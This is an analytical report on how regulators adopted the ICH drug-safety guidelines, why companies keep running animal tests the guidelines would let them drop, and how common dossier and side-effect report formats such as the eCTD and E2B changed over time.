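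The 2024 survey covered 64 guidelines, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. All 19 authorities that the centre approached replied, as did 26 companies (a 70% response rate). The authorities were ten newer members, the five founding and standing members (the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Switzerland) and four observers (Argentina, Cuba, Nigeria and South Africa). *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that ICH meant to use the results to decide which newer members could stand for election to the Management Committee.

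Among newer members, implementation of the Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. For Tier 3 it rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, mostly because Brazil, China and Turkey caught up. The 2019 survey did not measure Tier 3 in a comparable way.

GMP Publishing's *ICH*, a summary of the 2024 results, shows large differences behind the averages. Nine of the ten newer members applied at least four of the five Tier 2 guidelines, and the tenth applied two. Tier 3 scores ranged from 5% to 95%, with three authorities below half. The trend figures cannot be simple averages of these ten scores, which would be at least 76% for Tier 2 and less than 77% for Tier 3. They probably follow a smaller group of authorities that also took part in earlier rounds. If so, the rise to 79% describes regulators that have been members for several years, and a typical newcomer applies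 fewer of the guidelines.

The five older members had implemented between 86% and 100% of a selection of Tier 3 guidelines, but their adherence ranged from 28% to 86%. The gap looks worse than it is, because the percentages would fit a list of only about seven guidelines, and those with the lowest scores were recent, so some reviewers may have had few chances to use them. One of the four lowest was S1B(R1), the addendum that lets companies skip the two-year rat study in some cases, which was also among the least applied guidelines in the newer member countries. A company that relied on the addendum in 2024 could therefore still face a regulator applying the older rule.

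S5(R3), the revised guideline on fertility and pregnancy, had a similarly slow start. *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) listed it among the guidelines that regulators were still implementing or had not begun to implement. The survey closed in March 2021, about a year after ICH finished the revision, so some of the delay was normal. Respondents attributed slow uptake of guidelines in general to problems including too few staff, conflict with local requirements and poor understanding of the text.

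ICH commissioned the surveys and benefits from good results. Regulators reported on themselves, and the newer ones had a committee seat to gain. The companies' answers are a useful check, because companies suffer when a regulator claims to follow a guideline and then asks for something different. In all three rounds, their answers mostly agreed with the regulators'. However, companies were less content in a separate survey by ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. Its respondents complained that varying interpretations of ICH guidelines were holding back new technology, and 48% named regulatory challenges as a significant disincentive to investing in it, according to SmartBrief's *Industry, regulators rally against barriers to innovation*. Both results can be true, because two regulators can each faithfully apply their own reading of a guideline and still ask for different things.

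### Why regulators adopted the guidelines

*Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018) attributes adoption mainly to economic interdependence. Governments want access to foreign markets and new medicines, and if they see drug regulation as a technical matter, they are more willing to let ICH, a joint body of regulators and companies, write the standards. National authorities then turn ICH's "soft power" into state policy. The argument draws on documents and 26 interviews, but the comparison covers only the European Union, Britain, France, the United States, Canada and Japan, so it is better evidence about why the founders harmonised than about why Brazil or Ghana followed them.

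Access to export markets gives countries a clear reason to align their manufacturing rules. In November 2026, for example, Singapore was due to join the EU's list of countries whose oversight of active-ingredient factories the European Commission accepts as equivalent to its own, which should make it easier for Singapore's factories to export to Europe. Market access is a weaker reason to adopt the safety guidelines on animal tests. A Korean company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to satisfy the FDA whether or not South Korea has adopted the guidelines. Exporters still have a reason to ask for adoption, because it lets them use the same studies at home.

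In both the 2021 and 2024 surveys, implementation of Tier 3 guidelines, which have no deadline, was six percentage points higher than that of Tier 2 guidelines, which have one. The comparison is rough, because some Tier 2 guidelines require new computer systems for exchanging reports of side effects, whereas a regulator can adopt a guideline on animal studies by publishing a document. But it suggests that ease of adoption did more to spread the safety guidelines than formal pressure from ICH through deadlines. Governments may also have pressed one another through trade talks or aid, which the surveys would not have detected.

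Borrowed expertise is the explanation that best fits the safety guidelines. A small authority may have only a few toxicologists, but by issuing a notice it can use a text that specialists from three regions spent years negotiating. Australia's one-line adoption of S7A is consistent with this, as is the first full survey's finding that authorities put most guidelines into effect without changing them (Brennan, 2019, *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry*).

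Some regulators were surely also convinced that the tests were good. Swissmedic regards a guideline adopted by consensus as a statement of the current science. But whether a country applies a guideline seems to depend mainly on how long the country has belonged to ICH and how new the guideline is. This looks more like trust in ICH than a separate judgement on each test, because regulators that had examined each test themselves would probably have accepted some guidelines, altered others and rejected a few.

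When 20 regulators require the same animal study, most of them may be relying on the few authorities that wrote the guideline rather than on their own scientists' review of the evidence. When opinion turns against a test, the evidence will again come mainly from the countries with the specialists to produce it, and the other countries will have to decide whether to follow them.

### Rules written for richer countries

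Critics worry that poorer countries have adopted standards designed around the needs of the companies and regulators that founded ICH. The guideline on stability testing, Q1, partly supports this concern. Its 2003 version based storage conditions on the climates of the European Union, Japan and the United States, although medicines in much of Africa and South-East Asia have to withstand more heat and humidity. Regulators must still apply Q1 and two other guidelines before they can join ICH.

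Taking part also costs money, because members pay a fee and their own travel to meetings, and a candidate has to attend several before it gains a vote. Industry associations can join only if they represent companies worldwide, which excludes the national associations that many local manufacturers belong to. An official of Brazil's regulator raises this problem in ICH's anniversary publication and advises new members to consult local companies and academics while a guideline is still in draft.

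The safety guidelines probably burden local industry less than the quality guidelines do. They apply mainly to new drugs, while many manufacturers in poorer countries make generic copies and can rely on the original product's animal studies. The burden is heavier for a public laboratory developing a new treatment for a tropical disease, because it needs much the same studies as a multinational company but has a far smaller market to recover the cost from.

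In the anniversary publication, contributors argue that poorer countries should aim for full use of the key guidelines rather than minimal standards. There is a good case for this, because their patients need safe drugs as much as patients elsewhere do, and a regulator with few specialists would struggle to write a better set of tests alone. Harmonisation should also bring new medicines to these countries sooner, although the benefit may be modest. Wiktorowicz and colleagues cite an estimate that only one new drug in nine is a significant therapeutic advance.

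Doubts about who writes the rules also arise in richer countries. Röttger-Wirtz, in *The Interplay of Global Standards and EU Pharmaceutical Regulation*, questions whether even the European Union, a founder with a vote on every guideline, can legitimately rely on ICH standards as heavily as it does. Newer members have gained some influence since 2015. In June 2024 the Assembly elected Brazil, China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia to the Management Committee. All four have large drug markets or wealthy governments, while the poorest countries still rely mostly on submitting comments during public consultation.

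## Why one company or regulator rarely departs alone

The founding regulators all let a company justify a different approach to a safety test, so a company that thinks a test is worthless could try to leave it out. Few do, because most new drugs are sold in many countries, and a refusal in one important market can cost far more than the test.

### The strictest market

A company developing a drug for worldwide sale wants to run each study once. Suppose four regulators would approve the drug without a certain animal study, but a fifth requires it. The company has to run the study or give up the fifth market, and once it has run the study, it gains nothing from the other four regulators' permission to skip it. So companies tend to run every test that a regulator in any of their important markets may require.

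The FDA acknowledges in its April 2026 progress report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies*, that new guidance from one regulator has limited effect because "developers must still satisfy the most conservative regulatory requirements in their target markets". The FDA oversees the world's largest drug market, so if it can't free companies from a test by itself, smaller regulators have little chance of doing so.

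Biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs whose patents have expired, are an example. Early rules required companies to compare the copy with the original in animals. But both products are usually human or human-like proteins, which animals' immune systems tend to attack, and laboratory tests of how the products work were often better at detecting differences between them. The FDA and the EMA began to waive the animal study routinely, and many countries removed the requirement. In *Global Harmonization of Biosimilar Development*, Kirchlechner and Cohen (2025) examined the rules of 68 countries and seven regional bodies and found that at least eight countries still required the study in July 2024: Argentina, Brazil, China, the Dominican Republic, Iran, Iraq, South Korea and Thailand. A company that wants to sell in those countries has to run the study or risk refusal.

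Kirchlechner works for Sandoz, which sells biosimilars and would save money if the requirement disappeared, but anyone can check the list against the published rules. The list also suggests a limit to the strictest-market effect. A company might well stay out of the Dominican Republic to avoid paying for an animal study, but it is much less likely to give up China or Brazil. A strict regulator affects what companies do worldwide only if its market is worth more to them than the test costs.

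### A model of the company's decision

A simple model shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of regulators. The figures are invented for illustration. A company that skips a test saves S if all n regulators accept the omission. If any of them refuses, the company has to run the test late, and the delay costs it D. Each regulator accepts with probability a, independently of the others, so the chance that all of them accept is aⁿ. The expected gain from skipping the test is

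aⁿS − (1 − aⁿ)D

Suppose S is $4 million and D is $40 million. With one regulator and a 90% chance of acceptance, the company nearly breaks even, with an expected loss of $0.4 million (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 40 = −0.4). With five such regulators, the chance that all accept drops to 59% and the expected loss grows to $14 million.

| Regulators | Chance that all accept | Expected gain from skipping the test |
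|---|---|---|
| One, 90% likely to accept | 90% | −$0.4 million |
| Five, each 90% likely to accept | 59% | −$14.0 million |
| Five, one certain to accept and the others 90% likely | 66% | −$11.1 million |
| Five that always decide alike, 90% likely to accept | 90% | −$0.4 million |
| Five, each 99% likely to accept | 95% | +$1.8 million |

In the third row, one regulator changes its policy alone. Its promise to accept the omission improves the company's position by about $3 million, but the company would still expect to lose money by skipping the test. Skipping pays only if the chance that all the regulators accept exceeds D/(S + D), which is 91% with these figures. If the regulators decide independently, each of five would have to be 98.1% likely to accept, and each of twenty 99.5% likely.

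Real regulators don't decide independently. They read the same studies and one another's guidance, and smaller authorities often follow larger ones. The three major agencies have recently moved in the same direction on monoclonal antibodies, a large class of biological drugs. In December 2025 the FDA proposed dropping most six-month studies in monkeys. The EMA's *Non-human primates in safety testing of human medicinal products* (2025) lists waiving six-month antibody studies among the ways to use fewer monkeys. The PMDA, Japan's drug review agency, cites documents from both agencies in its paper on antibodies and suggests that three months of dosing can be enough. If regulators always decided alike, a company would face no more risk with five of them than with one. With a 90% chance of acceptance, it would still expect a small loss, so correlation helps most when regulators are already very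 likely to accept.

Getting regulators to agree in advance can help more. If the company asks all five before the test would have to start, it can still run the test on time if one objects, and avoid the $40 million delay. Skipping the test is then worth 59% of $4 million, or about $2.4 million, minus the cost of asking. This works even if the regulators disagree with one another, as long as they answer in time and keep to their answers.

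The model probably overstates the loss in one respect, because it assumes that a refusal by any one regulator costs the full $40 million. A company can often launch in the other countries while it runs the missing test for the regulator that refused. If each refusal cost $8 million instead, the expected loss with five regulators would be $1.6 million. That is much smaller, but still more than the company would save by skipping the test.

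A company that avoids testing on monkeys probably saves little compared with what a delay could cost it. According to the FDA, developing a monoclonal antibody costs $650 million to $750 million, and a typical programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each. The monkeys therefore cost up to about $7 million, or 1% of the total, not counting the cost of running the studies. The FDA's sources include a cost calculator from Emulate, which sells organ-on-a-chip devices as a substitute for animals. If Emulate has overstated the price of monkeys, the saving is even smaller.

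### What has grown up around the tests

Laboratories and governments have spent decades building up the equipment, records and skills that the standard tests need. Much of this investment makes the next standard study easier to run and interpret, but helps less with a new method.

Many drug companies pay contract laboratories to run their animal studies. These laboratories need animal rooms, trained handlers and pathologists. A two-year rat study uses 600 to 800 animals, according to *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development*, and a pathologist checks more than 50 types of tissue for disease. A company can order such a study from a laboratory that has run many of them, but it may have to pay for the first few attempts to make a new method work reliably.

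Laboratories also keep records of the untreated control animals from their past studies. Suppose three of 50 treated rats develop a certain tumour and none of the 50 controls in the same study do. The three cases could easily be chance if the tumour appeared in up to 6% of the controls in earlier studies, but they are a warning if the laboratory has almost never seen it in an untreated rat. Laboratories have no such record for a new method and can build one only by using the method many times, which was part of the trouble with the engineered mice.

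The quality rules also took a long time to build. Good laboratory practice is a set of standards from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, the standards cover how to lay out a laboratory to prevent contamination, clean and calibrate equipment, handle animals, and record and store results. National inspectors check that laboratories comply, and *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes on-site evaluations of the national inspection programmes. A regulator in Tokyo can therefore have some confidence in a study from an Ohio laboratory that its own staff have never visited.

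The OECD countries turned this confidence into an obligation in 1981. Under their decision, which *Mutual Acceptance of Data* summarises, a government must accept another country's nonclinical safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and good laboratory practice. A 1989 act set out how governments recognise one another's inspections. The system now covers the OECD's 38 members and seven other countries.

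Under this obligation, a government can't demand a repeat test merely because the work took place abroad, but it still decides which tests it requires and what it concludes from the results. The obligation doesn't cover methods that have no agreed test guideline, so a company that uses one has to persuade each government separately. For medicines, the laboratory standards matter more than the OECD's test methods, because ICH's own guidelines describe most of the studies. Good laboratory practice is less of an obstacle to new methods than the rest of this investment, since a laboratory can calibrate its equipment and archive its results just as well when it works with human cells.

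Reviewers' experience is harder to transfer. A toxicologist who has read reports of rat studies for twenty years knows which changes in a liver are common and which are alarming. The FDA says reviewers' skill in evaluating new methods is one of the things that still has to change. It also notes that its review divisions specialise by disease or product type, while a single computer model might be relevant to cancer, heart and brain drugs. Each division may then see too few examples to become confident in the model.

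The money and time that companies and regulators have already spent on the old test have made it cheaper to order and easier to defend. This gives them a reason to choose it for every new drug, even though in theory spending they can't recover shouldn't affect what they do next.

### Testing more than the guideline requires

If companies fear refusal, some can be expected to run tests that the guidelines let them skip. The best evidence on this concerns the choice of animal species for testing biological drugs.

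Under guideline S6, a company normally tests a biological drug in a rodent and a non-rodent, often a monkey, if the drug has its intended effect in both. These first studies last about a month and support the first human trials. Since ICH revised the guideline in 2011, one species, normally the rodent, has usually been enough for the later, longer studies if the early results in the two species were similar or the drug's mechanism explains them. However, the guideline does not define "similar", and companies and regulators disagree about whether it includes a drug that harmed neither species.

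*Opportunities for use of one species for longer-term toxicology testing* (Prior, Baldrick and colleagues, 2020) reports data on 172 experimental drugs from 18 companies. Companies tested 133 of these drugs in two species and dropped to one for only eight. They kept both for the other 125, although respondents thought in hindsight that one species would have led to the same decisions for 81 of them. Prior and colleagues suggest that companies may keep the second species to avoid regulatory risk and delay.

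These figures overstate how often companies tested more than they had to. Most of the 133 drugs were small molecules, the conventional chemical drugs for which ICH expects two species throughout, and many of the drugs had not yet reached the long studies. Only 11 had gone through long studies under S6 after early tests in two species. For five of them, the early results differed between the species, which is a good reason to keep both. For the other six, the results were similar or showed no harm, so the guideline favoured testing in one species, but companies kept both for four of them. That is a small number of drugs, and the survey did not record why the companies kept both species.

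*Exploring the Definition of "Similar Toxicities"* (Prior, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) describes a later survey that did ask for reasons, with data on 142 monoclonal antibodies from 11 companies. For 32 antibodies, companies had to choose between one species and two for the long studies, and they used two for 18. Companies gave standard practice as the main reason for six of the 18, different results in the two species for six, and a regulator's request for five. For the last one, whose early results were similar or showed no harm, the company also cited its timetable.

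In studies that started by 2011, companies kept both species for nine antibodies, and the main reason for five of them was standard practice. From 2012 they kept both for another nine, but standard practice was the main reason for only one. For four others, the main reason was that a regulator had asked for a second species after the company proposed using one. Companies seem to have relied less on habit once the guideline was clearer, while some regulators still asked for more than it normally required.

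Companies did drop to one species for five antibodies in the later period. If those five count as successes and the four requests as refusals, companies succeeded in five of nine cases. This is a very rough estimate, from a tiny sample, of the chance that every regulator accepts, but it is far below the 91% a company would need in the model. Companies that expect a refusal may have learned to do so from experience.

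Two companies described cases at the same symposium. Eli Lilly kept both species in long studies for six antibodies, although only one had shown different toxic effects in the two species. The reasons for the other five included early studies that were too short to settle the question, a regulator's opinion, and a development schedule that left no time to consult a regulator. The long studies of these five found no toxicity in either species. At Genentech, monkeys given an antibody intended to treat diabetes and liver disease developed an immune reaction that removed much of the drug from their blood, and the company proposed testing it only in mice. The FDA disagreed and suggested ways to continue in monkeys. Genentech then ran a 12-week monkey study, in which the same reaction and severe weight loss limited the dosing. After that, the FDA accepted mice alone for the six-month study.

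Regulators do often agree to testing in a single species. The FDA searched its files up to 2019 and found 62 biological products for which companies had gone from two species to one, though often because the drug did not work properly in the second species or provoked an immune reaction there. Prior and colleagues also cite a review of 23 antibodies that the EU authorised between 2016 and 2019. Companies started with two species for about a third of them and dropped one in most of those cases. So precautionary testing is common enough to matter but not universal.

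The extra species can also protect patients. For their 2020 paper, Prior and colleagues asked panels of specialists to judge from the early results for 35 drugs, without seeing the long studies, whether one species would have been enough from then on. The panels would have dropped a species for 14 small molecules. For five of these, the long studies showed new toxic effects in the dropped species. One was an inflammation of the arteries in dogs that may have no bearing on people, but the others included effects on the liver, kidneys and male reproductive organs. The panels would also have dropped a species for eight biological drugs and peptides, without missing any new toxic effects. Eight cases are too few to be very reassuring, because even if dropping a species missed effects for 30% of such drugs, a sample of eight would have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

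The evidence supports keeping two species for small molecules and gives some support for using only one for many antibodies. The panels worked from brief summaries, and a company with the complete data might choose better. But a toxicologist who drops a species and misses a serious effect will have to explain the decision, while few people will criticise an unnecessary monkey study.

Companies may test too much even when they have only one regulator in mind. The FDA's 2025 proposal on antibodies did not make clear whether a short monkey study would be enough for phase 2 and phase 3 trials as well as for the first trial in people. Genentech warned that this uncertainty could push companies back to six-month studies to avoid a clinical hold, an FDA order that stops a trial (Craven, 2026, *Stakeholders ask FDA to expand guidance on streamlining testing*). A company needs to know that the regulator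 will still accept the shorter study several years later, when much more money is at stake.

### The case for common tests

The same rules that make it hard to stop using a test also prevent much repeated work. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's chemical safety programme saves governments and companies about €309 million a year after costs. The estimate covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), but not medicines.

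About two thirds of the saving comes from pesticides. Companies introduce about 11 new ones a year, and testing each costs around €21.5 million, for a total of €236.5 million a year. The OECD assumes that each pesticide goes on sale in 3.5 regions on average and that, without common rules, each region after the first would reject 35% of the test data. Companies would then spend another €207 million a year repeating tests. For new industrial chemicals, the OECD estimates that its programme reduces the number of animals used by 32,702 a year, or 56%. Computer predictions and comparisons with similar chemicals account for nearly 10,000 of that reduction, and accepting foreign data accounts for the rest.

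The OECD was assessing its own programme, and it based the rejection rates on a survey of companies. If regions would reject only half as much data as it assumes, the saving on pesticides would also halve, but it would still be many times the programme's cost of €8 million a year. Companies also had to repeat drug studies before ICH existed, so harmonisation has probably brought savings of the same kind for medicines, although we can't tell from these figures how large they are.

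Common tests also make results comparable. A reviewer who sees liver damage in a six-month rat study can compare it with results for earlier drugs tested the same way, some of which thousands of patients have since taken. Researchers also need comparable data to find out which tests are unnecessary. Prior and colleagues could combine results from 18 companies because most had run similar studies under the same ICH guidelines. If each company had chosen its own methods, it would have been much harder to tell whether testing in a second species added anything.

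The OECD's calculation leaves out the cost of keeping a common test after a better one exists. But abolishing common guidelines would not remove that cost, because a company would still have to satisfy the strictest of its important markets, and each regulator could add its own tests. The animal study for biosimilars, for example, remains in national rules that differ from one another. Kirchlechner and Cohen want regulators to agree on a single worldwide development programme, and the FDA considers continued work through ICH essential to its plans for reducing animal tests.

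An advantage of separate national rules is that one country can drop a test without waiting for a joint decision. Regulators dropped the biosimilar study at different times over about a decade, and companies can now leave it out of any programme that avoids the eight countries that still require it. With a shared guideline, regulators can end a test in all their markets at about the same time, but they first have to agree to drop it.

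## Common formats for drug dossiers and side-effect reports

ICH has also harmonised how companies arrange and send their data. Two regulators can accept the same application format and still disagree about which animal studies belong in it. The main standards are the Common Technical Document for drug applications, a medical dictionary called MedDRA, and the E2 guidelines on reporting side effects.

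### The application file

Before the Common Technical Document, companies wrote a different application for each region. The FDA wanted long analyses that combined the safety and efficacy results of all the trials. European regulators wanted expert reports, in which named specialists assessed the chemistry, the animal studies and the trials. Japanese regulators wanted a detailed summary in Japanese. The underlying study reports could be the same, but staff had to summarise, number and cross-reference them three times. A late correction meant changing all three files.

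ICH agreed on the common format in November 2000, and the European Union and Japan made it compulsory in 2003. It has five modules:

- Module 1: application forms, proposed labelling and other documents that each region specifies for itself.
- Module 2: overviews and summaries of the data in the other modules.
- Module 3: the drug's composition, manufacture and storage (quality).
- Module 4: reports of the nonclinical studies.
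- Module 5: reports of the clinical trials.

Companies now submit drug dossiers in the electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD) format. An eCTD contains the documents and an index file that records where each one belongs and whether it replaces an earlier one. A company amending its application sends only the new documents, and the regulator's software uses the index to assemble the current version. Both sides therefore need software for the same version of the eCTD, but regulators are moving to version 4 at different times. Japan made version 4 compulsory in April 2026, according to MedDeviceGuide. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Industry clamors for clearer guidance on transition to ICH M4Q(R2)* that the European Union will follow in 2027 for drugs it authorises centrally, and the United States by 2029.

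### Which side effects a company reports, and how fast

Guideline E2A, from 1994, covers urgent reports during clinical trials. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, puts their life at immediate risk, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also class other medically important events as serious. Seriousness depends on the outcome, not on how intense the symptom feels, so a severe headache that passes in an hour is usually not serious.

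A reaction is unexpected if its nature or severity does not match what the company has already told investigators about the drug. If the company's brochure lists hepatitis, a first case in which hepatitis rapidly destroys the liver is still unexpected.

A company must send an urgent report when a reaction is serious and unexpected and there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. If the case is fatal or life-threatening, the company must report it within seven days of learning of it and complete the report within another eight. It has 15 days to report other urgent cases. American regulations contain the same 7-day and 15-day limits, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA updates set the stage for broader use of harmonized standards*. A companion guideline, E2D, covers drugs already on sale. Companies put most other reactions into periodic reports.

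Regulators can count cases only if everyone uses the same words for them. In the 1990s the FDA, the Japanese authorities and the World Health Organization each had a separate list of terms, so a company might code one patient's reaction several times. MedDRA replaced these lists from 1999. It arranges terms in five levels, from everyday descriptions up to organ systems. For example, "feeling queasy" is listed under "nausea", which is grouped with other stomach and bowel symptoms under "gastrointestinal disorders". MedDRA is available in 27 languages, according to GMP Publishing.

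E2B defines the electronic side-effect report. Each report has fields for the person who reported the case, the patient's age and medical history, each reaction and its outcome, test results, and each drug with its dose, dates and reason for use. It also includes a free-text narrative of the case.

### Thirteen years to replace a report format

ICH reopened E2B in 2003, but its members did not agree on the new version, E2B(R3), until 2012. AgencyIQ attributes part of the delay to ICH's decision to stop developing its own electronic message standards and work with outside standards bodies instead. ICH published the new version in 2013, and regulators took up to 13 more years to switch to it. The dates below come from ICH training material (2026) and, for the United States, from the FDA.

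| Regulator | Began accepting the new version | Accepts only the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | April 2016 | April 2019 |
| European Union | November 2017 | June 2022 |
| Brazil | Late 2020 | Early 2026 (scheduled) |
| United States, drugs on sale | January 2024 | October 2026 |

China planned to require the new version for trial reports from May 2019 and to finish the change for marketed drugs in 2022, according to ICON's *A Global Outlook* (2019). The FDA's dates for trial reports were April 2024 and April 2026, and it extended the changeover for marketed drugs by six months.

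Japan stopped accepting the old version in April 2019, but the FDA's main drug database could not accept the new one until January 2024. A company that sent reports directly from its own database to both regulators therefore had to produce both versions for nearly five years. Small companies could avoid some of this work by typing reports into a regulator's web form.

According to ICH's training material, a company has to match every field in its database to the old and new reports, and some fields do not correspond. For example, the old field for a test result accepted words as well as numbers, while the new one accepts only a number, and words go in a separate field. The company then tests its system with each regulator, and may have to test again after a software upgrade.

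Archives are harder because regulators want to search old and new reports together. The Japanese part of the training material describes a regulator that found conversion so burdensome that it kept separate systems for receiving the two versions. It then converted the old reports to the new format and stored them in an additional database where staff could search everything.

Staff also have to learn the new rules. About 80 members of Japan's industry association helped develop a guidebook to E2B. The guidebook went through four editions for the old version of E2B and has had three for the new one. The European Union asked organisations that used its web form to start training six months before the new system opened.

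The old version can affect reports sent in the new one. E2B(R3) raises the limit on narratives from 20,000 characters to 100,000, but ICH suggests that companies may want to keep to the old limit so that the text is not cut off when they export it in the old format. Regulators that had already switched could then receive shorter narratives because other regulators had not. Few cases need more than 20,000 characters (over 3,000 words), so the loss was probably small.

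This was lock-in for at least part of the 13 years. ICH's members had already agreed that the new version was better, and nobody could use it everywhere until the last large regulator was ready. But the changeover would have taken years in any case. Japan published its regional instructions in September 2013 and dropped the old version five and a half years later, so a determined regulator probably needed about that long.

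The FDA took more than twice as long. By ICH's timeline, it began defining the extra fields for its main drug database in 2019, although AgencyIQ notes that the FDA had announced a first regional guide in 2016. The agency was also moving applications and safety reports from paper to electronic form. Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the FDA's vaccine database had used the new format since 2015. Much of the delay seems to have come from the FDA's priorities, and companies bore a large part of the cost because they had to keep the old version running.

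MedDRA changes much faster. Its managers release a new version twice a year, and ICH recommends that companies and regulators start using it for case reports on the same day, about two months later. A new release mostly adds or moves terms and leaves the structure alone, so users can load it into their existing software.

### Industry's request to switch together

The current layout of the dossier's quality module, M4Q(R1), dates from 2002. ICH published a concept paper for its replacement in November 2021 and endorsed a draft on 14 May 2025. FDA's edition of the draft, *M4Q(R2) The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals*, would make the quality section of Module 2 the main basis for the regulator's assessment and Module 3 a store of supporting detail. For each material, companies would describe what it is, how they make it, how they control its quality and how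 they store it, in that order.

Companies worry most about the changeover. A drug may stay on sale for decades, and its maker will change suppliers, equipment and factories many times. Many of these changes require the company to amend the quality module in every country where it sells the drug. If some regulators want the new layout while others still want the old one, the company has to keep two dossiers and write each amendment twice.

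PhRMA, the American industry association, therefore asked regulators to put M4Q(R2) into effect as close to simultaneously as possible, according to RAPS's *Industry calls for synchronized implementation of ICH M4Q(R2)* (2026). PhRMA supports the revision but accepts that ICH may be unable to impose a date. The new layout is due to apply to new products from June 2027, with no clear date for older ones. The working group had not finished the revision as of June 2026. If M4Q(R2) takes 19 months to go from draft to final text, as the stability guideline did, companies will have about six months to prepare.

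European companies had similar concerns. Eglovitch reports that EFPIA expected to spend considerable resources on new templates, procedures and writing software. At least five companies and associations asked for a guide to the differences between the two layouts, and ICH issued one in January 2026, according to RQA's *ICH Expert Working Groups issue updated technical documents for three guidelines* (2026).

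The association for makers of non-prescription medicines objected to converting the dossiers of older products at all. It argued that this would take a lot of work without making the medicines any better or safer. It also feared that companies would have to convert dossiers twice, first to the new layout and later to a machine-readable format that regulators are planning. Its members have an obvious interest in avoiding the work, but the argument is reasonable for a product that has hardly changed in twenty years.

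Having every regulator adopt the revised layout on the same day would solve only part of the problem. For new drugs, companies want the revised layout and mainly fear that regulators will adopt it at different times. For old drugs, many companies would still keep the existing dossier because converting it costs more than they expect to gain. PhRMA would let each company decide whether to convert an older product. That would avoid wasted work, but regulators would have to read both layouts for as long as the unconverted products stayed on sale.

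### What a fixed format leaves free to change

The layout of a dossier does little to lock in particular tests. EMA's *ICH M4Q* refers companies to other guidelines for the data they need, and under the M4Q(R2) draft they leave out any section that does not apply to their product. Module 4 has headings for long-term and shorter cancer studies in animals, but also one for other studies, where a company can put results from a new method. Since 2002, ICH has kept this layout while revising its guidelines on biological drugs and on fertility and pregnancy, and allowing companies to skip the two-year rat study in some cases. An empty heading may prompt a reviewer to ask about the missing study, but the company can explain its absence in its summary.

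Changing a format also takes less evidence than changing a test. Before regulators drop an animal study, someone has to show that patients will be as safe without it, and experts may disagree about that for years. For a new format, regulators mainly need to know that it holds the same information and that the software works. One region can also add its own fields without making companies repeat a study. The FDA, for example, requires extra details about products that combine a drug with a device.

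Side-effect reports are different, because the fields affect what regulators can find. In the old E2B format, a company marked the whole case as serious or not. If a patient had liver failure and a mild rash, the case was serious, but no field showed that the rash was not. An analyst who counted serious rashes could get too high a number. In the new version, the company marks each reaction separately, which FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) lists as an improvement.

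The EMA met a related problem when it converted old reports to the new format. Mezher (2020), in *EMA*, reports that important information often had no field of its own and appeared only in the narrative, where it was harder to search for. Drug companies and the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala also had restricted access to the narratives, for privacy reasons, so some of the people looking for new side effects could not easily see this information.

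Regulators can fix some gaps quickly if the change fits the existing structure. ICH adopted a revised E2D in September 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols*). It covers newer sources of reports, such as digital platforms and company-run patient support programmes, but E2B(R3) had no codes for some of these. ICH published updated code lists in January 2026, and the FDA now accepts the new codes. This update took a small fraction of the time regulators had needed to move from the old report to the new one.

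Software can convert a date or a yes-or-no answer to a new format, but it can't work out which of a patient's reactions was serious if the company marked only the case as a whole as serious. The European database opened in December 2001 and could not take the new format until November 2017, so it holds 16 years of reports in the old one. Researchers who compare a drug's early years on the market with its later ones have to allow for the change in format as well as any change in the patients.

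## The two-year rat cancer study

Regulators took up to 13 years to switch to a side-effect report that they already agreed was better. Relaxing the requirement for the two-year rat study took nearly as long, from an industry proposal in February 2011 to a new ICH text in August 2022, but nobody knew at the start whether the alternative was good enough. ICH ran an experiment to find out, and the regulators who judged it later published the results case by case.

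### What the study involves and why toxicologists doubted it

The two-year rat study tests whether tumours are more common in rats given a drug than in untreated ones. It uses 500 to 700 rats and can take four years from booking the laboratory to the final report, according to *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (2024) by Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, who all represented industry in the ICH working group.

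ICH recommends cancer testing for most drugs that patients will take for six months or longer. Under the 1997 compromise, set out in guideline S1B, companies normally run the long rat study and either a long or a short study in mice. Biological drugs follow a separate guideline, S6.

Experts were already arguing about the value of lifetime rodent studies when ICH negotiated S1B, but they kept the studies because they had no alternative, according to EMA's *ICH guideline S1* (2016). That notice set out the rules of the later experiment.

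The main complaint is that rats develop some tumours for reasons that don't apply to people. Many drugs, for example, make a rat's liver produce more of the enzymes that break down foreign substances. The same enzymes remove thyroid hormone, so the rat's body stimulates the thyroid to make more, and after two years the gland may develop tumours. Toxicologists think this mechanism has little relevance to humans.

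In 1998 rats in the cancer study of Forteo, Eli Lilly's osteoporosis drug, developed bone tumours, and Lilly's clinical trials stopped. Lilly then ran long studies in monkeys, which indicated that the risk was specific to rodents, whose skeletons grow throughout life. The drug reached the US market in 2002, but only for women at high risk of fractures and for a limited course of treatment. The FDA relaxed its warnings in 2020, after studies of patients found no sign of the cancer. Vahle works for Lilly and has an interest in this story, but the case shows how a false alarm in rats can restrict a drug for two decades.

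### Predicting the result from older data

In 2011 Frank Sistare of Merck and colleagues pooled data on 182 drugs from 13 companies. They looked for three warning signs that companies can usually check for before starting the two-year study: worrying tissue changes (such as excess cell growth) in shorter rat studies, disturbed hormones, and a positive test for DNA damage. Among drugs with none of these signs, 82% produced no tumours in the two-year study. Sistare's team judged that the tumours in the other 18% were of doubtful relevance to people. According to the EMA notice, an estimated 30% to 40% of drugs might qualify.

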